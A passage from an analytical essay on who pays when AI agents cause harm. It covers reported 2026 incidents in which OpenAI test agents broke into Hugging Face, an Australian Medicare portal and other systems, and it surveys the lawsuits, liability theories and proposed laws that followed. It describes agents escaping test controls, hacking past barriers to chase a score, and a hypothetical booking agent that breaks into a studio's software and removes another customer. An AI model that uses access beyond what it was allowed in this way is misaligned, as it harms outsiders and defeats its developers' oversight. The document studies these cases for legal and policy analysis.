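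The breach was small, but the response involved Services Australia's security analysts and testers, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, a task force and a review across government. Officials have also begun moving sensitive Medicare data to new systems. Three other government systems may have been affected, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026), and OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June. Stone asked officials how much staff time the Medicare investigation had taken and what other work had to wait, but nobody could say.

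OpenAI apologised, promised to set up a task force in Australia, and will fund government work with credits from a $1 billion fund that subsidises the protection of essential services, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to compensating a victim. The credits presumably buy OpenAI's own services, which cost the company less to provide than the credits' face value. They may help prevent another breach, but they do not compensate the agencies for the hours they spent dealing with this one.

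The Australian government has said it will pursue criminal charges if it can. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent cannot legally intend or know anything. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that a person or the company had intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw.

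Faster notice would reduce the cost of future incidents, because victims could search recent records and fix a security flaw before anyone else used it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company now reports incidents immediately (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government plans to make reporting compulsory.

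### Who has paid so far

Public investigations have added further costs, which taxpayers pay. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

OpenAI is also paying for a review of 50 petabytes of records, which costs more than $500,000 a day. That gives it a financial reason to contain its agents better. But the review followed heavy publicity about Hugging Face, and OpenAI acknowledged some of the other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. A developer avoids this expense if nobody notices its agents' intrusions.

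| Cost | What is known | Who has paid | Compensation from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's response | Review of over 17,000 actions, total unknown | Hugging Face | None known |
| RubyGems' clean-up | Over 500 packages removed, registrations closed for days | RubyGems | None known |
| Checks by other organisations | Over 100 notified, total unknown | Each organisation | None known |
| Australian government's response | Several agencies involved, total unknown | Australian taxpayers | Credits for government work |
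| American investigations | Federal and state inquiries, total unknown | American taxpayers | None known |
| OpenAI's own review | Over $500,000 a day | OpenAI | Not applicable |

### Incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI told reporters that every major AI laboratory has had trouble with agents that act against their developers' intentions. Stone names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have reviewed their agents' behaviour and found they were losing control "alarmingly often". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents, though these are not necessarily break-ins and many may have harmed nobody outside the company.

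In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Like Hugging Face, the victims had to find out what the intruders had reached. But people outside Anthropic chose the targets and deceived the model about what it was doing, so Anthropic could say that someone had misused its product. OpenAI cannot say this about the attack on Hugging Face, because its own staff were running the agents.

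Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its operating company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled customers and the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the investigation by withholding details. Some of those incidents may not have harmed outsiders, since the complaint says the agents also compromised OpenAI's own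 systems.

In the complaint, Bonta writes that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem the whole industry shares, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Whether other developers share the problem bears on the fairness of the suit, but it doesn't change a victim's costs.

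The first of Bonta's two legal theories is public nuisance, which covers conditions that harm a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court can order whoever is responsible to end the hazard and sometimes to pay for removing it. In an earlier California nuisance case, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards clearing lead paint from homes. A similar fund here might pay for outside monitoring of OpenAI's tests. It would not repay Hugging Face, because its purpose would be to remove a continuing hazard, not to compensate for past harm.

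OpenAI could argue that each intrusion affected one organisation and then ended, so there is no lasting condition to remove. Courts have sometimes resisted wide uses of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought the judgment stretched nuisance law too far.

The second theory is unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted the 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than the cost of half a day of OpenAI's review. Each would owe $1.75 million if it counted the 700 agents, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million customers who had read a misleading statement about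 safety. The last approach has a precedent from 2022, when a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for more than 200,000 violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

So the allegation that OpenAI misled people may affect the size of the penalty more than the attack itself does. The victims would receive none of the penalties, because California reserves that money for enforcing its consumer protection laws.

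According to Smalley, Bonta also wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost through OpenAI's practices. California's supreme court has interpreted this part of the law narrowly, holding in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that a defendant has to give back only money or property that belongs to the claimant. OpenAI never received the wages Hugging Face paid its staff during the clean-up, so it may have nothing to give back. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false statement about safety would have a better claim.

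### The LASST suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, had sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court on 29 September. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and that making others bear the harm from its unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice. It points to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. In LASST's view, OpenAI was asking the public to pay for protection against risks that OpenAI was creating. A fair reply is that criminals also have powerful AI, so organisations would need better defences even if OpenAI had never run its test.

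Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But LASST does not seek damages, so it will not get back the money it diverted even if it wins.

LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, told Lotz he hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. An injunction could protect future victims, including the many who would lose too little to sue. But the word "knowingly" would be a problem if agents got out again without anyone at OpenAI intending it. LASST tries to address this by alleging that OpenAI's employees or officers acted with actual knowledge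 or "in willful blindness", meaning they avoided finding out what they suspected.

OpenAI says it has acted on the Hugging Face incident and that the suit is "completely without merit".

The law that LASST cites also provides the remedy that best fits the victims' losses. It lets the owner of a computer system sue an intruder for the cost of checking whether the intruder altered or damaged anything, and a court may add the owner's legal fees. Hugging Face and the other victims had to do this checking, and the recovery of legal fees could make even a $4,000 claim worth bringing. Victims would still have to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. Delangue chose not to sue, and Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI and other AI developers, has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia may be even less willing to sue a customer.

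### Whether "rogue" is the right word

News reports, politicians and AI companies have called the agents "rogue". Nguyen and colleagues object that the word makes the incident sound like a machine acting on its own, when people at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the safeguards and restarted the test. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, calls the milder term "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because models are programmed to overcome obstacles. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales points out that a developer can prevent such attacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

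There is no sign that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack brought the company little but trouble. Some security researchers suggested that a badly configured test environment was the whole cause. If so, a better environment would solve the problem. But if capable agents will pursue a high score by any route they find, each new model may get past barriers that held the last one, and the people building those barriers need to study the agents' behaviour as well as the managers' decisions. This matters because many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems or written instructions to keep test models under control, according to testimony by the evaluation group METR cited in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

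OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, just as Coase's cattle-raiser did not want his steers in the neighbour's crops. Calling a steer a stray is accurate, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the crops or build the fence. Similarly, the word "rogue" is harmful only when people take it to mean that nobody could have prevented the attack. In California, AB 316, which both LASST and Lotz cite, already prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The defendant can still dispute whether it took enough care, and the next section considers how much that should matter.

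Where liability does depend on intent, as in the possible Australian prosecution, the word can still help a company. It describes the July attack poorly, because OpenAI restarted the test after its agents had already taken over an internal system. It fits the start of the Medicare intrusion better, since that agent had an ordinary research task and there is no public evidence of a comparable warning about it. Even so, OpenAI had chosen to run the agent without the safeguards of its public models, and it took 54 days to notice the intrusion. It then waited another 30 days to tell the Australian government, a delay in which no agent played a part.

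## Negligence, product liability and strict liability for AI

Suppose OpenAI could show that it had taken every reasonable precaution before its agent broke into the Medicare portal. Under negligence, it would owe Australia nothing, and taxpayers would pay for the clean-up. Under strict liability, it would owe the full cost. Under product liability, the result would depend on whether the agent was defective and whether an agent OpenAI was running itself counted as a product.

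Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for the damage an AI agent does or how careful its developer has to be. Unless legislators act first, courts will have to adapt rules they developed for cars, chemicals and explosives.

### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a kind of harm that courts compensate. American judges often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a reasonable firm takes a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The skipped check in the first section would have cost $1.0 million and prevented a $1.5 million loss, so skipping it was negligent. If the check had cost $2.0 million,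 the firm could have skipped it and the outsiders would have had to bear the loss.

In a product liability case, the victim has to prove that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused the harm. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers. If one bottle in a million explodes because of a fault in the glass, the maker pays however careful it was. But every copy of a program is the same, so most claims about AI are about its design or its warnings. For design claims, many American states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to a test of whether the designer took enough care. Courts in other states consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

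A model's design may also change after release. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data, so a court has to decide which version to judge.

Traditional strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The victim has to prove only that the defendant carried on the activity and that its danger caused the harm.

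All three rules mainly protect people and their property. American courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, partly because one accident can cost thousands of businesses money. In 2019, California's supreme court rejected claims from businesses that lost trade after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of households from their homes. A company that spends a week checking its servers after an AI agent breaks into them may therefore recover nothing under any of these rules, unless the court treats the intrusion as damage to property or a statute gives the company a claim. For many victims of AI agents, this limit may matter more than which rule applies.

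### How much care, and how much activity

A negligence rule gives a developer a reason to take reasonable care, but a developer that has taken such care pays for none of the harm that remains. In a 1980 article, the economist Steven Shavell showed that this affects how much of a risky activity people undertake.

Suppose a developer could sell an AI agent for six kinds of work, such as making bookings or ordering supplies. In each, the agent would do $50 million of damage a year to outsiders. A monitor that blocks suspicious actions costs $10 million a year for each kind of work and cuts the damage to $20 million, so it is worth having. The six kinds of work are worth $60 million, $45 million, $35 million, $25 million, $15 million and $5 million a year to the developer and its customers.

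| Rule | Monitor | Kinds of work sold | Outsiders' uncompensated loss | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 6 | $300m | −$115m |
| Negligence | Yes | 5 | $100m | $30m |
| Product liability for unsafe design | Yes | 5 | $100m | $30m |
| Strict liability | Yes | 3 | 0 | $50m |

Under negligence, the developer installs the monitor to avoid paying damages and sells the agent for any work worth more than the $10 million the monitor costs. Product liability gives the same result here, because the agent's design is unsafe only without the monitor. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for the $20 million of damage that the monitor doesn't prevent, so it drops the work worth $25 million and the work worth $15 million, each of which would cost it $30 million.

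How much this matters depends on how much harm remains. If the monitor cut the damage to $2 million instead of $20 million, the developer would sell the same five kinds of work under negligence and strict liability, and the rules would differ only in who paid the remaining $2 million.

Strict liability is also easier for judges to apply. They have to measure the harm, but they don't have to decide whether a particular monitor was worth its cost, which the developer can judge better than they can.

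Strict liability can also stop useful work. Suppose the work worth $25 million is searching for security flaws, and it brings users of free software another $10 million in benefits they don't pay for. The total value is then $35 million, and the cost is $30 million. A strictly liable developer would still drop the work, because it would pay for the harm to outsiders but receive nothing for the benefit to them. Victims who expect full compensation may also take less care, although courts can reduce the damages awarded to careless victims.

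### An agent, a full class and a lost place

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Australian told his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the studio's booking software and took another customer off the list. Suppose this happened, the other customer had paid $30 for the class, and the studio spent $2,000 finding out what the agent had changed.

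A negligence claim against the user would probably fail. Asking for a place in a full class isn't careless, because people cancel. It would be careless if he knew the agent had bypassed security before, or if he told it to get him in by any means. The studio has a better claim against the developer. By late 2026 several AI companies had reported agents entering systems without permission, so a careful developer would have expected it. The studio would still have to name a precaution, such as training the agent to stop when a site refuses it access, and show that the precaution would have worked.

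A product liability claim would depend on the agent's design. An obvious alternative, which would cost very little, is an agent that asks its user before it cancels a stranger's booking. The developer might reply that its agent is a service, not a product, or that an agent that keeps stopping to ask is much less useful. The second reply is weak here because few legitimate tasks involve cancelling other people's bookings.

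Under strict liability, the studio would have to prove that the agent entered the system and removed the booking, but it would not have to name a precaution or describe a better design. It would also have to establish who carried on the dangerous activity. That is harder than when one company sets off dynamite, because one company may have built the agent, another sold it and a customer given it the task. Under all three rules, a court might refuse both claims because the losses were purely financial.

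If the man had given the job to a human employee who broke into the system, he might have had to pay even if he had been careful, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which someone else is liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

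### Dividing the bill

Four parties may have contributed to the lost place: the model's developer, the company whose computers host it, the deployer that turned it into a booking assistant, and the user. Under Calabresi's cheapest-avoider test, their shares of liability change if anyone can download the model.

| Party | If the developer runs the model itself | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
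| Developer | Can train, monitor and correct the agent, so bears the largest share | Loses control on release, so bears a smaller share unless it released a model it knew to be unsafe |
| Host | Bears little, since it mostly supplies computers | Bears little, unless it ignored warnings about the agent |
| Deployer | Bears a share if it gave the agent too much freedom | Bears the largest share, since only it can add safeguards and monitor the agent |
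| User | Bears a share only for a reckless instruction | Bears most of the loss if he ran the model on his own computer |

The Drexel University law professor Anat Lior similarly told Axios that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Suppose a court put 10 per cent of the studio's $2,000 on the developer of a downloadable model, 80 per cent on the deployer and 10 per cent on the user, and the deployer had gone out of business. If each party owes only its own share, the studio collects $400. If the parties are jointly liable, the studio can collect the whole $2,000 from the developer, which then has little chance of recovering $1,600 from the deployer. Joint liability protects victims, but developers might respond by no longer giving models away, and small companies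 and researchers who depend on free models would lose them.

Much therefore depends on when a change to a model releases its developer from liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group focused on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a product liability bill for American states to adopt. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. People began stripping the safeguards from downloadable models soon after developers first released them, so a developer could hardly call that unforeseeable. Under such a rule, the developer of a downloadable model would often remain liable.

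### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* begins with the questions courts leave out of negligence cases. If a driver in a large SUV hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, Weil expects a court to ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model.

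Weil then argues that standard testing is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A developer might do all of it and still know that users will get around the model's safeguards. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing if someone then used the model to run a huge internet scam. The Institute for Law & AI similarly warned US senators in a statement that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. One reason is that courts often treat a criminal's decision as breaking the causal link between the maker of a tool and the victim's harm.

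Weil therefore compares developing frontier AI (the most advanced models) to blasting or keeping a pet tiger. These unusual activities can do great harm even when done carefully, and whoever undertakes them pays for the harm their danger causes. A developer liable in this way would have to weigh the damage it expected against the benefits of a release, and might wait until it had better safeguards. Weil argues that developers can make this decision better than regulators because they know more about their own systems.

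Weil uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that liability would slow innovation. If a model's benefits exceed the harm it does, the developer and its customers can pay the damages and still benefit. Liability would slow AI only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and that is when society should want developers to slow down. This answer is incomplete because developers and their customers do not receive all the benefits of a model, as the example of the agent that finds security flaws shows.

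Weil also accepts that strict liability would miss some harms. If a company publishes research that helps its competitors catch up, and they respond by rushing out a dangerous product, victims could not sue the company that published the research. People also could not sue over AI-written misinformation that affects an election. For disasters too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses (discussed in the next section).

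Weil's argument understates what courts can do under negligence. In 1932, Learned Hand held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. A whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, so a developer that ran only the tests its competitors ran could still be found negligent. But the radio was a known and inexpensive device that would have saved the barges. Weil's argument is stronger where nobody has yet invented a precaution that would prevent the harm.

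### Whether courts would accept it

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Many American courts consider an activity's value to the community when deciding whether it is abnormally dangerous. They also consider whether the activity is common, which weighs against strict liability for AI because more than a billion people use it. Weil could reply that only a few companies develop frontier models, just as few people do blasting even though many live in buildings whose foundations required it.

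Courts have also reserved strict liability for dangers that care cannot remove. In 1990, a federal appeals court heard a claim by a railway company that had paid nearly $1 million to clean up a toxic chemical that leaked from a tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because the leak was caused by carelessness, which the threat of a negligence suit was enough to deter. A judge might apply the same reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. Negligence law would be enough if disconnecting the test from the internet would have prevented the attack, but the case for strict liability, as with dynamite, would get stronger if capable agents kept getting past barriers that careful engineers thought were sound.

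Calo accepts that negligence is harder for victims to prove while AI safety standards are still emerging, but expects it to push companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. The standard of care also rises as companies learn. After 2026, a developer that tested a model's hacking ability on a machine connected to the internet would struggle to show that this was reasonable.

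Abraham and Sharkey, specialists in tort law (the body of law on compensation for wrongs), also have confidence in the courts. In *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, a podcast about their recent paper, they argue that a judge can hear a claim today, while a regulator may still be working out what to require. Catherine Sharkey had already argued in a 2024 article, *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, that product liability is well suited to AI. Her model is American medical devices, which face both federal approval and lawsuits. Lawsuits over devices already in use can reveal information that regulators lacked when they approved them, and she sees a similar role for lawsuits over AI systems that change after release.

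Existing law also lets people sue without anyone having to define frontier AI, as any special rule for it would require. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Victims don't always have to explain how a model works, either. If a self-driving car runs a red light, to use Lior's example, a court can reasonably infer that something was wrong with the car.

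This confidence is most justified for injuries, where courts can draw on a century of product cases. It is less justified for the organisations that spent hours checking their systems in 2026, because the same case law limits recovery of financial losses. Product liability also fits poorly when a developer has not sold or released the model that caused the damage.

Ohm also proposed strict liability for AI developers and deployers when a cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. That would cover a hospital whose emergency systems an agent shut down, but not Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute has a second model bill that would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes spares ordinary uses of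 AI, but it leaves out the smaller losses that companies could afford to cover.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and deaths

The best-known American rulings so far come from Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. She alleges that the app's personalised characters contributed to the death of her 14-year-old son, who took his own life in 2024. The company argued that the law protects a chatbot's words as speech.

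In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. George Mason University (2026) reports that she refused in July to let the defendants appeal immediately, and that one journalist called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco moment".

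The comparison with tobacco is premature. Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove her claims. In January 2026, court filings showed that Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, had agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it meant that no jury decided whether the app's design was defective. Because Conway is a trial judge, her ruling does not bind other courts.

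OpenAI faces about a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance, according to Axios. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

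Under negligence, OpenAI's argument bears on whether the company took reasonable care and whether ChatGPT caused the death. Under product liability, a maker usually has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is very easy to foresee that teenagers will get around safeguards. The parents would still have to show that a safer design would have prevented the death.

These users had at least chosen to talk to a chatbot, though a child's agreement to a company's terms counts for little. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself. Adams was a third party to those conversations and could not have agreed to their risks. All three liability rules cover the kind of harm she suffered, so the dispute is about fault, defect and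 cause.

### Europe's directive and California's rule

The European Union has chosen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if the maker was careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. The maker is also responsible for defects that arise later, for example through an update, while the product is still under the maker's control.

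The directive also makes a case easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the harm.

But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The fitness studio could not claim because it is a business, nor could the customer who lost a place, because missing a class is not one of those harms. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

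Makers can also still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product, which is an important defence for AI. Member states can remove it. Where they don't, victims bear some of the harm that remains after a developer has taken every known precaution. That remaining harm led Weil to propose strict liability.

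The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped victims, including businesses, who sue over a defendant's fault, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that the fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses therefore depend on national laws, which differ. French law compensates purely financial losses caused by someone's fault, while Germany's general negligence rule does not.

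California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes only the defence that an AI acted on its own. In the fitness case, the agent's developer could not argue that the agent alone had decided to hack the studio. The developer could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the hacking, because the law preserves arguments about foreseeability and causation. An AI system's unpredictability can therefore still help the defendant in a negligence case.

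### Three bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. Hawley compared AI with a toy car that breaks and injures a child, for which parents can sue the manufacturer (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if it had taken "all possible care". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that calling AI a product would close off arguments for immunity under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what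 their users post.

Several details would help victims. A product's design would include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that it never designed the agent to hack. Victims could claim for financial and reputational losses, removing an obstacle the studio and its customer would face under the older rules. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, which would protect Americans harmed by a foreign company's free model.

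However, the bill is poorly suited to the events of 2026. A victim would have to show that the product was unsafe "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had not sold or released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The bill also seems unclear on whether businesses can sue. Its headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court might decide that Hugging Face had suffered harm under the act but could not sue over it.

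Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

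For developers, this is a negligence standard, but it suits the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing they were capable of it. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the decision to restart the test on 7 July would be central.

Whether victims could sue under the new rules depends on the final text. The existing hacking law lets a victim sue for losses of at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating an intrusion, but it rules out suits over negligently designed software. Congress would have to change that rule for victims to sue developers over poor safeguards under this law. Even then, an organisation whose only loss was the $4,000 it spent checking its systems would fall below the threshold.

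The bill would also expose executives to prison for failing to take reasonable care, and Murphy wants them to face prison. Criminal law usually requires a higher degree of fault. The threat of prison might make executives more careful, but it might also make them less willing to volunteer information about an incident.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act comes closest to Weil's position. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Trahan released the proposal on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft about harms that developers' agents cause (Targeted News Service).

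| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable care in design and warnings, strict liability for defective products | Reasonable safeguards for developers, knowledge of reckless damage for operators | Liability even with reasonable care |
| Defendants | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers |
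| Victims | Individuals, for physical, financial, reputational or emotional harm | Victims of hacking by AI agents | Third parties harmed by AI agents |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in 2025, not law | Announced in September 2026, not law | Discussion draft |

Reports conflict on whether the Hawley-Murphy bill had been introduced by early October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced, while LaCasse reported only plans to introduce it. A draft Senate bill from March 2026 also borrows much of the AI LEAD Act's approach, including its ban on contracts that waive a victim's rights (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

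In the example of the six kinds of work, only the CLAIM draft would give the developer a reason to stop selling the agent for the two that do more harm than good. The other bills would mostly encourage the developer to install the monitor. The draft's effect would depend on its definition of harm. If that covered only physical injury, a developer liable without fault would still owe the fitness studio nothing.

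## Why a right to sue may not make firms pay: contracts, proof, empty pockets and insurance

The liability bills before Congress would give more victims a claim. But a claim changes what a firm does only if the firm expects to pay most of the loss, as the example of the skipped check in the first section showed. A victim with a good case may still collect little because a contract limits the claim, the victim cannot get the evidence, or the firm has too little money. Some harms would also be too large for any court to deal with.

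### What customers sign away

Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cap the company's liability to a user at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) count only six months of fees, so a subscriber paying the same price could recover at most $120.

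Business customers face similar limits. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap liability at 12 months' fees, even for negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 uses the same 12-month period but lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, recorded the same exceptions in August 2026.

Most of these contracts also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's bill if an outsider sues.

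| Terms | Most the developer owes the customer | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 12 months' fees or $100 | None, unless the user is a business | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out |
| Anthropic, individuals | 6 months' fees or $100 | Any that arise from the user's use | San Francisco courts |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Those about its applications, content or breaches | Arbitration |
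| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees, except under indemnities | Those about its inputs or prohibited uses | Arbitration |

In return, both developers promise to indemnify business customers, but mainly against claims that the service or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. The indemnity would not cover claims over an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer.

Suppose a start-up pays OpenAI $50,000 a year and builds a booking assistant on its model, and the assistant does $2 million of damage to a chain of fitness studios. If the chain sues the start-up, the start-up can recover no more than $50,000 from OpenAI unless OpenAI was grossly negligent. If the chain sues OpenAI, OpenAI can ask the start-up to cover the claim because it concerns the start-up's application, though California courts seldom make one company pay for another's active negligence unless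 the contract clearly requires it. Outside these exceptions, the start-up bears nearly the whole loss, although a model developer that also runs the model is usually better placed to prevent the damage.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for supervising them as the task requires. Under these terms, the man who wanted a place in a full fitness class would have had little basis for asking OpenAI to pay his bill if he had used one of its agents.

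But the studio never agreed to any of this. A contract binds only its parties, so a cap or an arbitration clause cannot reduce the claim of a third party such as Hugging Face, Nippon Life or the estate of Suzanne Adams. An indemnity does not reduce the claim either, since it only determines who ends up paying after the victim has won.

Many third parties, however, are also customers. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim relating to its services, even one that arose before the user signed up. In 2024 Disney argued that a man could not take it to court over his wife's death after a meal at its Florida resort, because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service and the terms required arbitration. It dropped the argument after a public outcry. The developer of a popular chatbot could try the same argument against many of its victims.

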